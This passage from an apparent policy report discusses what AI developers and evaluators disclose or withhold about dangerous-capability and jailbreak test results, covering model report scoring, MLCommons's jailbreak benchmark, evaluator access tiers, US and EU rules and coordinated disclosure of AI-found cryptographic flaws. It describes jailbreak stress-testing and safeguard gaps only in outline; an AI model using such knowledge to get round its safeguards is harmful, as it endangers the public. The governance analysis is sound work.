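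The other option is attestation, in which the developer gives the withheld details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement about them in the model report. The developer then loses no marks for leaving out hazardous details, but it can't earn that credit just by writing "withheld for security reasons".

### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM criteria to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were marking against their own standard, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

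Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 to score. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion at least partly. Individual reports did much worse. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

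No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion. Security concerns may explain some of these omissions. But all three companies helped found the Frontier Model Forum, which had recommended in March publishing one redacted question from each benchmark.

Other omissions had no obvious security reason. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Including these scores in the report would not have helped an attacker, since they were already public, and would have changed how readers understood the results.

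### An attestation with a veto

Something close to attestation has happened in practice, though for a different risk. In February 2026, Anthropic published an argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, and it showed the evaluator METR some of the unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the published evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use of the model without any credible report of such automation.

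Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and the company had reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from unpublished correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. Readers could not have discovered this from Anthropic's report, and METR expected the company to correct the report.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. A veto makes such reviews less valuable, because readers never see the ones a company blocks. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive passages but not block a review. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished evidence out of the report, which readers would also like to know.

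### The MLCommons release of October 2026

MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, had to decide what to publish and what to leave out for eight AI systems at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often each system gives harmful answers when users try to get round its safeguards. All eight are open-weight, so no developer can fix every copy.

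Maple and colleagues published each system's overall grade and how much worse it did under attack. For each category of harm and each broad category of attack, they published one combined result for all eight systems. They withheld each system's results in individual categories, the attack prompts and the code. They published the automated judge's scoring rules and error rates, but not the models inside it or its exact settings. Authorised auditors can examine the withheld material.

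Pooling lets a reader learn that the systems as a group handle one kind of request badly, and that a certain system is weak overall, but not which system to choose for that request. If the pooled failure rate for a category were 40%, at least one system would have to fail at least that often, and a reader could still guess that it was the one with the worst overall grade. A skilled attacker could also download all eight systems and test them. The policy only denies attackers a shortcut, but no reporting policy could do much more when the models are already public.

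Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be. They also asked whether the content had a lawful purpose, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers were limited more by a lack of information or of materials. Unlike the formula for weighing disclosure, this method includes no explicit probability, but the last question partly covers how much publication would help an attacker.

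Weapons of mass harm and the sexual exploitation of children received equal scrutiny, but MLCommons expects to report the results differently. For weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled result, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Although content that sexually exploits children has no lawful purpose, child-safety experts advised that results for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to this abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

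This difference makes sense if different people could act on the results in the two cases. Many child-protection groups could press a developer or a hosting site about a particular model. Fewer people can do anything useful with knowing that one model gives the most help with weapons, and testers can tell them privately. However, the figures on child exploitation would also show offenders which model to choose. Maple and colleagues don't explain in detail why the benefit would be greater, and should do so when they publish the figures.

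In the October release, MLCommons withheld the results for individual systems in every category because it could not give proper margins of error. A member organisation had argued that results this sensitive must be accurate, and MLCommons made accuracy a condition of publication.

One obstacle is that each category has only 24 original prompts. If a system failed on 6 of 24 independent prompts, its failure rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 45%. A system that failed on 10 would look much worse, but its interval would overlap heavily with the first system's. Transforming the same 24 prompts in many ways produces more answers without adding independent questions.

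The automated judge is also unreliable. Its error rate is above MLCommons's target, and automated judges in the study tended to class safe answers as unsafe. If 5 of a system's 100 answers are unsafe, and the judge correctly flags all 5 but also flags 10% of the other 95, the reported rate would be about 14.5%, nearly three times the true one. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

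The pooled results and the overall grades come from the same judge, so they may share this bias. Pooled figures are easier to justify publishing because a mistake in one doesn't single out a developer or direct offenders to its model. The overall grades do name systems. They draw on prompts from all the categories, but the larger sample wouldn't correct any bias in the judge.

Withholding the same results for every system also prevents readers from inferring anything about a particular system from the omission. MLCommons already had preliminary results while it was still consulting on this approach, so it had not fully committed to it in advance, but readers can infer no more than if it had.

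### What developers disclosed and redacted in 2026

A developer that reports on only one or two of its own models can't hide a worrying score by pooling it with competitors' scores. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called their overall cyber abilities the strongest of any model it had released. It named several of the tests and reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Publishing this may attract attackers, but they would soon have discovered the models' abilities themselves, and defenders need to know how urgently to repair their systems.

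The same card's chemical and biological assessment is harder to check. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agrees that this is probably right but objects that the conclusion depends heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three on chemical weapons.

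The reviewers could also criticise one automated test, but only because Anthropic had disclosed its conditions. In a task on designing RNA sequences, people had up to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (short pieces of text), which the reviewers price at $50. They estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may understate what the model can do. Publishing these limits did not weaken security.

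They found no sign that a third party had checked the chemical and biological assessment, although Anthropic had given outsiders a similar version of the model to examine for other risks. An outside check would have been most useful for this assessment, because much of the evidence was expert judgement that readers could not see.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. The public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also leaves out preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. These reasons are not equally good. Danger to the public can justify leaving information out permanently, but a company should publish an unfinished analysis once it is complete, and it shouldn't base a safety claim on a trade secret that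 nobody outside the company has seen. Developers could easily mark each omission with its reason.

For the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. SecureBio, which assesses models before their release, goes further in its own reports. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they can't have results removed to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Every developer could add such a statement, and readers would learn more from it than from the length of the redacted passage.

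SecureBio publishes overall scores, not results for individual tasks, so that developers can't train towards particular tasks. Overall scores can still be informative if the report explains them. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that, after correcting for refusals, a new model scored higher than all but two others on two biology tests. It added that those two had refused 35% to 90% of the questions, so readers can see that their scores depend on which questions those models answered.

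Developers sometimes publish unflattering facts about themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had an AI model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. Once the gap is closed, such an admission is much more embarrassing than dangerous, so security is a poor reason to redact it.

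### Accuracy as a condition of publication

A report can contain everything on these lists and still mislead. If it overstates a danger, governments may restrict a useful model, and would-be attackers learn the product is worth trying. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model on safety grounds. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the company had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given its false-positive rate (how often it raises false alarms). AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* also quotes another commentator, Ajder, who thought Anthropic's claims substantial. Khlaaf and Ajder could both be right, because a true claim may still lack the figures outsiders need to check it. Publishing the missing figures would not have helped an attacker.

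Precautionary labels can overstate a danger by accident. OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises this as good practice. It is a prudent way to choose safeguards, but many readers will take "High" to mean OpenAI found the product can help make weapons. A developer in this position should write "we could not rule this out" beside the label.

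A report can understate a danger without any dishonesty, and people then relax when they shouldn't. In OpenAI's report on o3, the new model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later used its harder select-all version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI reported, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that equal scores on an easy test might hide real progress.

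A margin of error helps keep readers from reading too much into a high or low score. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. But the interval accounts only for chance in the selection of questions. Active safeguards, too little effort to draw out the model's abilities, and a biased judge can also distort the score, and the report has to describe these separately.

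MLCommons was right to make accuracy a condition for publishing its most sensitive results. A false claim that a particular model is especially helpful to criminals is unfair to its developer, and even a true one helps criminals choose which model to use. But if the condition applied to all results, a company could easily abuse it. Early results are always uncertain, so a company could delay publishing an unwelcome one until after the model's launch by continuing to refine the measurement.

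A team that withholds a result because it is unreliable should disclose that it ran the test, what is wrong with the measurement, and when it expects a better one. MLCommons did most of this when it explained the faults in its judge and its sample, and said that results for individual systems would follow once it could report them with margins of error.

Published reports also need corrections. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a dated list of changes at the front, including corrections to figures that had named the wrong model. SecureBio also publishes corrections to its reports. People who have already quoted a wrong number can learn of the error from a list of changes, but not if the developer only replaces the file.

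## Who may see withheld results, and who decides

A team that cuts a hazardous passage from its public report must still decide whether anyone outside the team should read it. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting on the mutant flu papers favoured publishing them in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for choosing who would get the withheld parts. At least one such system now exists for dangerous biological data.

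### Protein designs held by IBBIS

In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and its partners reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Other scientists needed the designs to check the finding, but the designs could also help someone evade the screening.

The researchers therefore gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The data and code are in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure promise before they receive anything.

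The tiers let the committee approve part of a request, so someone who only wants to check the statistics does not have to receive the software. The system also has rules for releasing material once the risk subsides and for handing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS a neutral third party. That is mostly fair, since a critic of the study doesn't have to ask its authors for the data. But IBBIS runs the system on an endowment from Microsoft. This is better than a yearly grant, because Microsoft can't threaten to stop paying. IBBIS also maintains its own free screening software, so a scientist who suspects a flaw in that software may have to ask IBBIS for the evidence.

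Microsoft's account mentions no way to appeal a refusal. It also gives no figures for how many people have applied or how long they waited. Outsiders would need those figures to judge whether the committee is too strict.

### From application to publication

Medical databases have handled similar requests for years. For restricted studies listed on ImmPort, a US immunology database, a separate repository verifies the applicant's identity, reviews the request, has the parties sign a data use agreement and provides a secure download. FaceBase's *Access Standards Required Credentials for Controlled Access* (2026) gives approved users access for a set period and only for the purposes in their research statement. These rules mainly protect patients' privacy, but the same steps would work for hazardous test results.

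Checking identity is much easier than checking purpose. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at a US Army laboratory, although some scientists dispute the evidence. Ivins would have passed any check of identity, employer and research topic.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, nevertheless recommend identity checks for people who use biological AI tools, in three tiers modelled on the rules against money laundering. They argue that screening users' requests instead works badly because software can't reliably predict what a new protein will do. An access system should also keep checking readers after approving them, as banks do with account holders, because a reader's job or intentions may change.

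Where people read withheld results matters as much as who reads them. The most hazardous transcripts belong in a supervised reading room or on a server that records every file opened. A statistician could send an analysis to the server and get back only the totals. Readers should have accounts that expire and see only what their task requires.

Readers also need to know what they may publish. They should be free to publish their conclusions, including unfavourable ones, once someone has checked the text for hazardous details. The check should have a fixed time limit, because the checker could otherwise block publication by delaying indefinitely.

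An applicant who is refused can't argue about material they have never seen. The person hearing the appeal therefore needs access to both the material and the application, and shouldn't have taken part in the first decision. A month would normally be long enough for an appeal, and the outcome could be a lower tier of access instead of a yes or no.

### Access levels for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need more than documents because they also test the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

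| Level | Access to the model | Developer's own test results | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, with safeguards on or off | Assertions about the results, including any that conflict | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Retrain the model on the evaluator's data and see the probabilities behind its words | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities |
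| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal workings | Full reports, transcripts and analyses of the safeguards | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the evaluation |

At the first level, a developer might only answer yes or no when the evaluator asks whether its internal tests agree with the evaluator's findings. OpenAI gave METR this kind of assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict its own. The evaluator has to trust the answer, but a company takes a bigger risk by answering a specific question falsely than by staying silent.

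At the second level, the evaluator can read a description of the methods and spot a test that was too small or too easy. Only the transcripts, which are shared at the third level, can show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers gave up too soon. But transcripts may name pathogens or reveal weaknesses in the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting whatever isn't central to the result and restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security.

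They think developers could offer AL2 today. The access developers give has fallen short of even AL1, since two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Too little time also makes other kinds of access less useful, because an evaluator with five days can't read a thousand pages of transcripts.

AL1, the lowest access level, includes the design of the safety filters and the logic behind refusals, which an attacker would value more than most test scores. Charnock and colleagues describe this level as "minimal information", which can mislead, because an evaluator who has it still needs good security.

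The proposal also largely lets the developer choose the level of access. Charnock and colleagues say the conditions for requiring deeper access need more research. Until someone sets those conditions, a company with a worrying model can choose the level least likely to reveal the problem.

### What each group would do with the results

The developer has the strongest claim to know about specific weaknesses, because it can fix them. But it might train the model to pass the test, so evaluators should keep back enough questions for a retest. In some tests, the developer sees none of the prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

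Government institutes can compare a test result with intelligence about real attackers, and they can warn hospitals or power companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the British and American institutes details of their safeguards, including known vulnerabilities. The risk is that governments also attack computers. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use for years, until someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. Criminals then used the tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017. An institute that receives hazardous results should have a written rule on whether it may pass them to the military or to spies.

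Independent auditors can check a company's claims on the public's behalf, but they depend on the companies for access and often for income, and they may reveal one client's secrets to another. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. Its founding paper set out four levels of assurance so that readers could tell a light check from a thorough one.

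An auditor can check withheld material by reading only a sample of it. Suppose a developer has withheld 200 passages on security grounds, and 10 of them are merely embarrassing. An auditor who picks 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10 in the sample. This works only if the auditor chooses the sample and can recognise a bad reason for secrecy.

Academics are good at finding errors of method and usually have no product to sell. But their buildings are full of visitors and their careers depend on publishing, so withheld results shared with them could get out. Many of them would need only the scores on individual questions, not the questions themselves.

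Other AI companies need to know about a weakness if their own models probably share it. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, according to its *Publications* list. But a competitor could use a result to win customers, and a technique for drawing out a dangerous ability may help the competitor build a more capable model. Competitors will often need only a description of the type of weakness to test their own products.

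Affected communities include people who live near a laboratory, volunteers who maintain free software and groups that support victims of abuse. They bear the risk, and they may notice harms that specialists overlook. They seldom need the hazardous details, but they need to know how likely the harm is and who would suffer it. The usual secrecy agreement defeats the purpose of including them, because it stops their representatives from telling the community anything. Representatives should at least be able to say in public whether they think the precautions are adequate.

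Foreign governments have a good claim in principle, because epidemics and computer worms cross borders, but some of them might use the information to attack. A developer or government can share a warning and a defence widely while keeping the technique to a few allies. Even allies can't count on getting access, though. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could get early access to models under the US government's new rules. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the rules prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute mostly tests models that American companies build.

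### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results and give it to the AI Office on request. The EU began enforcing these duties in August 2026.

The Act's code of practice is voluntary but goes further. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a full safety report on each such model, normally by the time they put it on the market. They publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out sensitive material. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so the public has to trust that the regulator has enough experts to understand the material only it can see.

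The code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues read this as including model versions with the fewest safeguards and, for most serious risks, at least 20 business days of testing. They concede that the wording leaves room for disagreement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from its internal use of its models.

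A developer may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Requiring a reason is a good rule, because a company that redacts to avoid embarrassment has to put a false reason in writing. But no official automatically reads the unredacted version, so the false reason may go unnoticed without an investigation.

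There is no equivalent federal law. In *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require transparency reports from all frontier developers and annual independent audits of the larger ones.

Export controls can also limit who sees a result. Under the main US rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. Most test scores are not controlled, but some laboratory methods for listed pathogens are, and so is some technology for breaking into computers.

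These rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain freely. Oddly, this means a team may need a licence to show a passage privately to one foreign colleague, but not to publish it for everyone. (The separate rules on military technical data are stricter about publication.) Teams with international members therefore need legal advice before they set up a reading room, and they shouldn't treat the exemption for published material as evidence that publishing is safe.

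### The unpublished US framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

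Under the framework, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before release, and "trusted partners" can get early access to strengthen their defences. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. The White House explained the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it.

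Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told Axios that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define either term. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and the company's employees would have limited access. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* relays a later report that the White House planned to add open-weight models once they reached frontier-level abilities.

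An outsider found a possible flaw in the framework from the leaks alone. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* cites an objection from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a company may run earlier, less safe versions internally if its employees can't use the finished model during the review. The White House may have an answer, but outsiders can't check.

People who usually disagree about AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a sceptic of regulation, said there might be good reason to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook restrains companies only if people outside them know what it requires. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two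 dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight, which companies can release their products and which customers get them. The government can reply that the scheme is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* confirms that the order forbids using it to create mandatory licensing. The Center for AI Safety doubts that the scheme will stay voluntary in practice, because the government has already tried to restrict frontier models through a supply-chain designation and export controls.

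On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of its 30 records, totalling 60 pages, on the AI testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the office's letter. The records are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that the government cites as the record of its legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The stated grounds for withholding them include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of official deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

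The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves where to look for it and reveal the developers' customers. The government could still publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner and the number of partners in each industry.

The case for withholding the framework is weak. Officials had already explained it to staff from several competing companies, so it is hard to believe that every line of its seven pages would endanger the country if published. If it does contain a sensitive threshold, the government could black that out and publish who makes the decision, what happens to a company's secrets and how a developer can object. The public needs this information to judge the programme, and it is of little use to an attacker.

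### When the developer controls the release

The US framework also shows how the companies under review can influence the rules. Data Privacy + Security Insider reported that the government circulated a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. It is reasonable to consult developers because they know things about their models that officials don't, but when the government consults three of them in private, the public can't tell whether a change corrects a technical error or favours the companies.

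Conflicts are sharper when a company controls findings about its own product. In a well-known case from medicine, Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of the thyroid drug Synthroid worked just as well. Synthroid's maker had paid for the study, and the contract required the company's written consent to publish. Dong withdrew the paper from the medical journal *JAMA* in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, and it came out only in 1997. Meanwhile, patients and insurers kept paying for the more expensive drug.

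An AI developer can also withhold bad results, and more respectably, because it can claim that they are too dangerous to publish. Sometimes that will be true. Publishing a finding that a chatbot helps with weapons would both embarrass the company and endanger the public, so the company has two reasons to withhold it and may not know which one explains its decision.

An independent board with no stake in the product can separate security reasons for withholding results from commercial ones. Funders shouldn't vote on release, though two members linked to funders could do so on Active Site's advisory board. The board can ask whether the developer would have withheld the same detail if the result had been favourable. If a company publishes the number of experts it consulted when they were reassured, but calls that number sensitive when they were alarmed, security isn't the reason for withholding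 it. The question is less useful for the main finding, because describing a dangerous ability is riskier than reporting its absence.

Like other reviewers, board members have reason to favour secrecy, so they should explain in writing why they are withholding something and review the decision on a fixed date.

Publication rights agreed in advance are probably the most useful remedy because they bind both sides before either knows the result. Under a sensible contract, the evaluator sends the developer a draft, and the developer has perhaps ten business days to mark hazardous details and genuine trade secrets but can't block anything else. A named third party settles disagreements. The evaluator may say publicly that the review took place, even if it ended early. METR has asked for similar terms after working under a veto.

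Some developers might stop inviting evaluators who insist on such terms, since most outside testing is voluntary. To keep companies from choosing the most obedient tester, evaluators could agree on a minimum contract, or the law could require one.

Whistleblower protection is for cases where all other safeguards fail. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only those employees, and mainly when they report to officials or managers, so an outside evaluator must rely on its contract. EU whistleblower rules are broader because they also cover contractors, and they have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

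None of these laws gives an employee a general right to post hazardous material online, and none should. A regulator is a safer recipient if it has someone who can receive the material securely and understand it.

### Whether restricted access is fair

Any system that checks credentials will favour people who already have them. FaceBase's rules, for instance, provide for an official who can legally bind the applicant's institution. A university in Boston has an office for this, but a freelance security researcher doesn't, and a small public health laboratory in a poor country may not either. If the reading room is in California, the laboratory also has to pay for flights and get visas for its staff.

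Smaller AI companies make a similar complaint about the US framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that they worry customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Stan (2026) notes in the headline of *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies are the ones that have read the rules. Nolan also reports that companies outside the framework face fewer obstacles while they try to catch up. That may help them, but they still can't plan for a threshold they haven't seen.

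Excluding governments from withheld results can also make everyone less safe. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sharing most of its bird flu samples with the World Health Organization, because companies in rich countries were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Countries didn't agree until 2011 on a system that tied the sharing of samples to a share of the benefits. Governments that learn about dangerous AI results only from the newspapers may likewise stop reporting their own.

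The usual reply is that hazardous details are not a benefit to distribute equally. If a transcript would help someone start an epidemic, sending it to 190 governments wouldn't make the world fairer, and a leak would probably hurt countries with weak health systems most. People in those countries are owed equal protection, so they should get the warning and the remedy as early as anyone else.

This reply is convincing for answer keys and the worst transcripts, as long as the warnings arrive. It doesn't justify keeping a testing programme's rules from small companies, because knowing them doesn't help anyone make a weapon. It also doesn't explain why the people who decide on access should all come from a few rich countries.

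Much of the unfairness is cheap to reduce. A regional health body could vouch for a small laboratory that has no legal office, and the organisation holding the data could pay for travel or open a second reading room in Nairobi or Jakarta. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) bases access to these tools on their level of risk, which also helps because most applicants want the less dangerous ones and can skip the strictest checks. Organisations that control access should publish how many applications they receive and refuse, by country and type of institution. If nearly every approval goes to the same dozen universities and companies, these organisations will have to show that others didn't apply or didn't qualify.

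## When a test uncovers a real weakness

Withheld test results usually describe an AI system, which its developer can retrain or take off the market. But a test may also uncover a weakness in something else people depend on, such as a web browser or an encryption method, and withdrawing the AI system doesn't fix that weakness.

### A score and a discovery

A benchmark built from known software flaws, such as CyberDualEval, measures how good a model is at attacks that somebody has already described. To test whether the model can find new attacks, testers have to give it current software or an unsolved problem, and it may then produce a working attack that nobody had before.

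Unlike a test score, which goes out of date when the next model appears, a discovery stays true even if the developer deletes the model that made it. Another model or person can also make the same discovery again.

A score mainly raises the question of how much the public should learn about the developer's product, but a discovery also creates duties to the owners and users of the flawed product. They urgently need to know about the flaw, and most of them have never heard of the test. The tester should check that the flaw is real, because a false report takes time away from real ones, and then tell whoever can fix it.

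### Report, deadline, fix, publication

Computer security has a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness tells those who can fix it before telling the public. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the product's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it, and the two agree on a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. The maker distributes a fix, and the finder publishes the details once users have had time to install it.

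The deadline matters because a maker who could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to pay to fix it. If the maker hasn't fixed the flaw by the deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway. This puts users at some risk, but it makes the next maker take the deadline seriously.

Repairing a flaw before publishing its details can work even when many companies share it. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious weakness in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Several large vendors prepared repairs in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference in August, but another researcher publicly guessed them on 21 July, 13 days after the repairs came out, and a firm that knew the answer accidentally confirmed it.

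A mathematical flaw in a cryptographic method is much harder to handle this way. Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them, and the same few methods are built into browsers, phones, bank cards, satellites and factory equipment. Thousands of organisations each have to replace the flawed method in their own products. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one, and some devices can't be updated at all.

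A 90-day deadline makes little sense when replacing the weak cryptography takes years. The US government's deadlines for moving its most important systems to newer cryptography fall in 2030 and 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). Publishing an attack after 90 days would put users at risk because of a delay that no single company could have prevented. But without a deadline, organisations may put off the work for years. In 2005, cryptographers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a common method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Many products still relied on SHA-1 when researchers carried out a practical attack in 2017.

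### Three disclosures in 2026

AI companies' work on cryptography led to three very different disclosures in the second half of 2026.

| Discovery | Did it affect cryptography in use? | Who outside the companies heard first | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No, HAWK was a candidate for a standard | HAWK's designers | The attack |
| Lattice papers, November | Only in theory | A panel of cryptographers and the US government | The full papers |
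| Weaknesses in current methods, December | Yes | The US government | A warning and advice to switch |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, meant it to withstand quantum computers, experimental machines that may one day break much of today's cryptography. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the scheme as experimental. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened it.

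According to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the release with them. The designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics when they withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication.

This was close to the easiest possible case of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic knew whom to tell, nobody had to replace anything, and withdrawing the scheme removed the danger completely. The standards competition exists to invite such attacks. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) mentions an earlier candidate that researchers broke on a laptop in about an hour.

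The HAWK work was also a warning. The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review, but the AI model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an attack. The people involved mostly managed the project and checked calculations. If the same attack had been found five years after HAWK's adoption, publishing it in full would have been much harder to justify.

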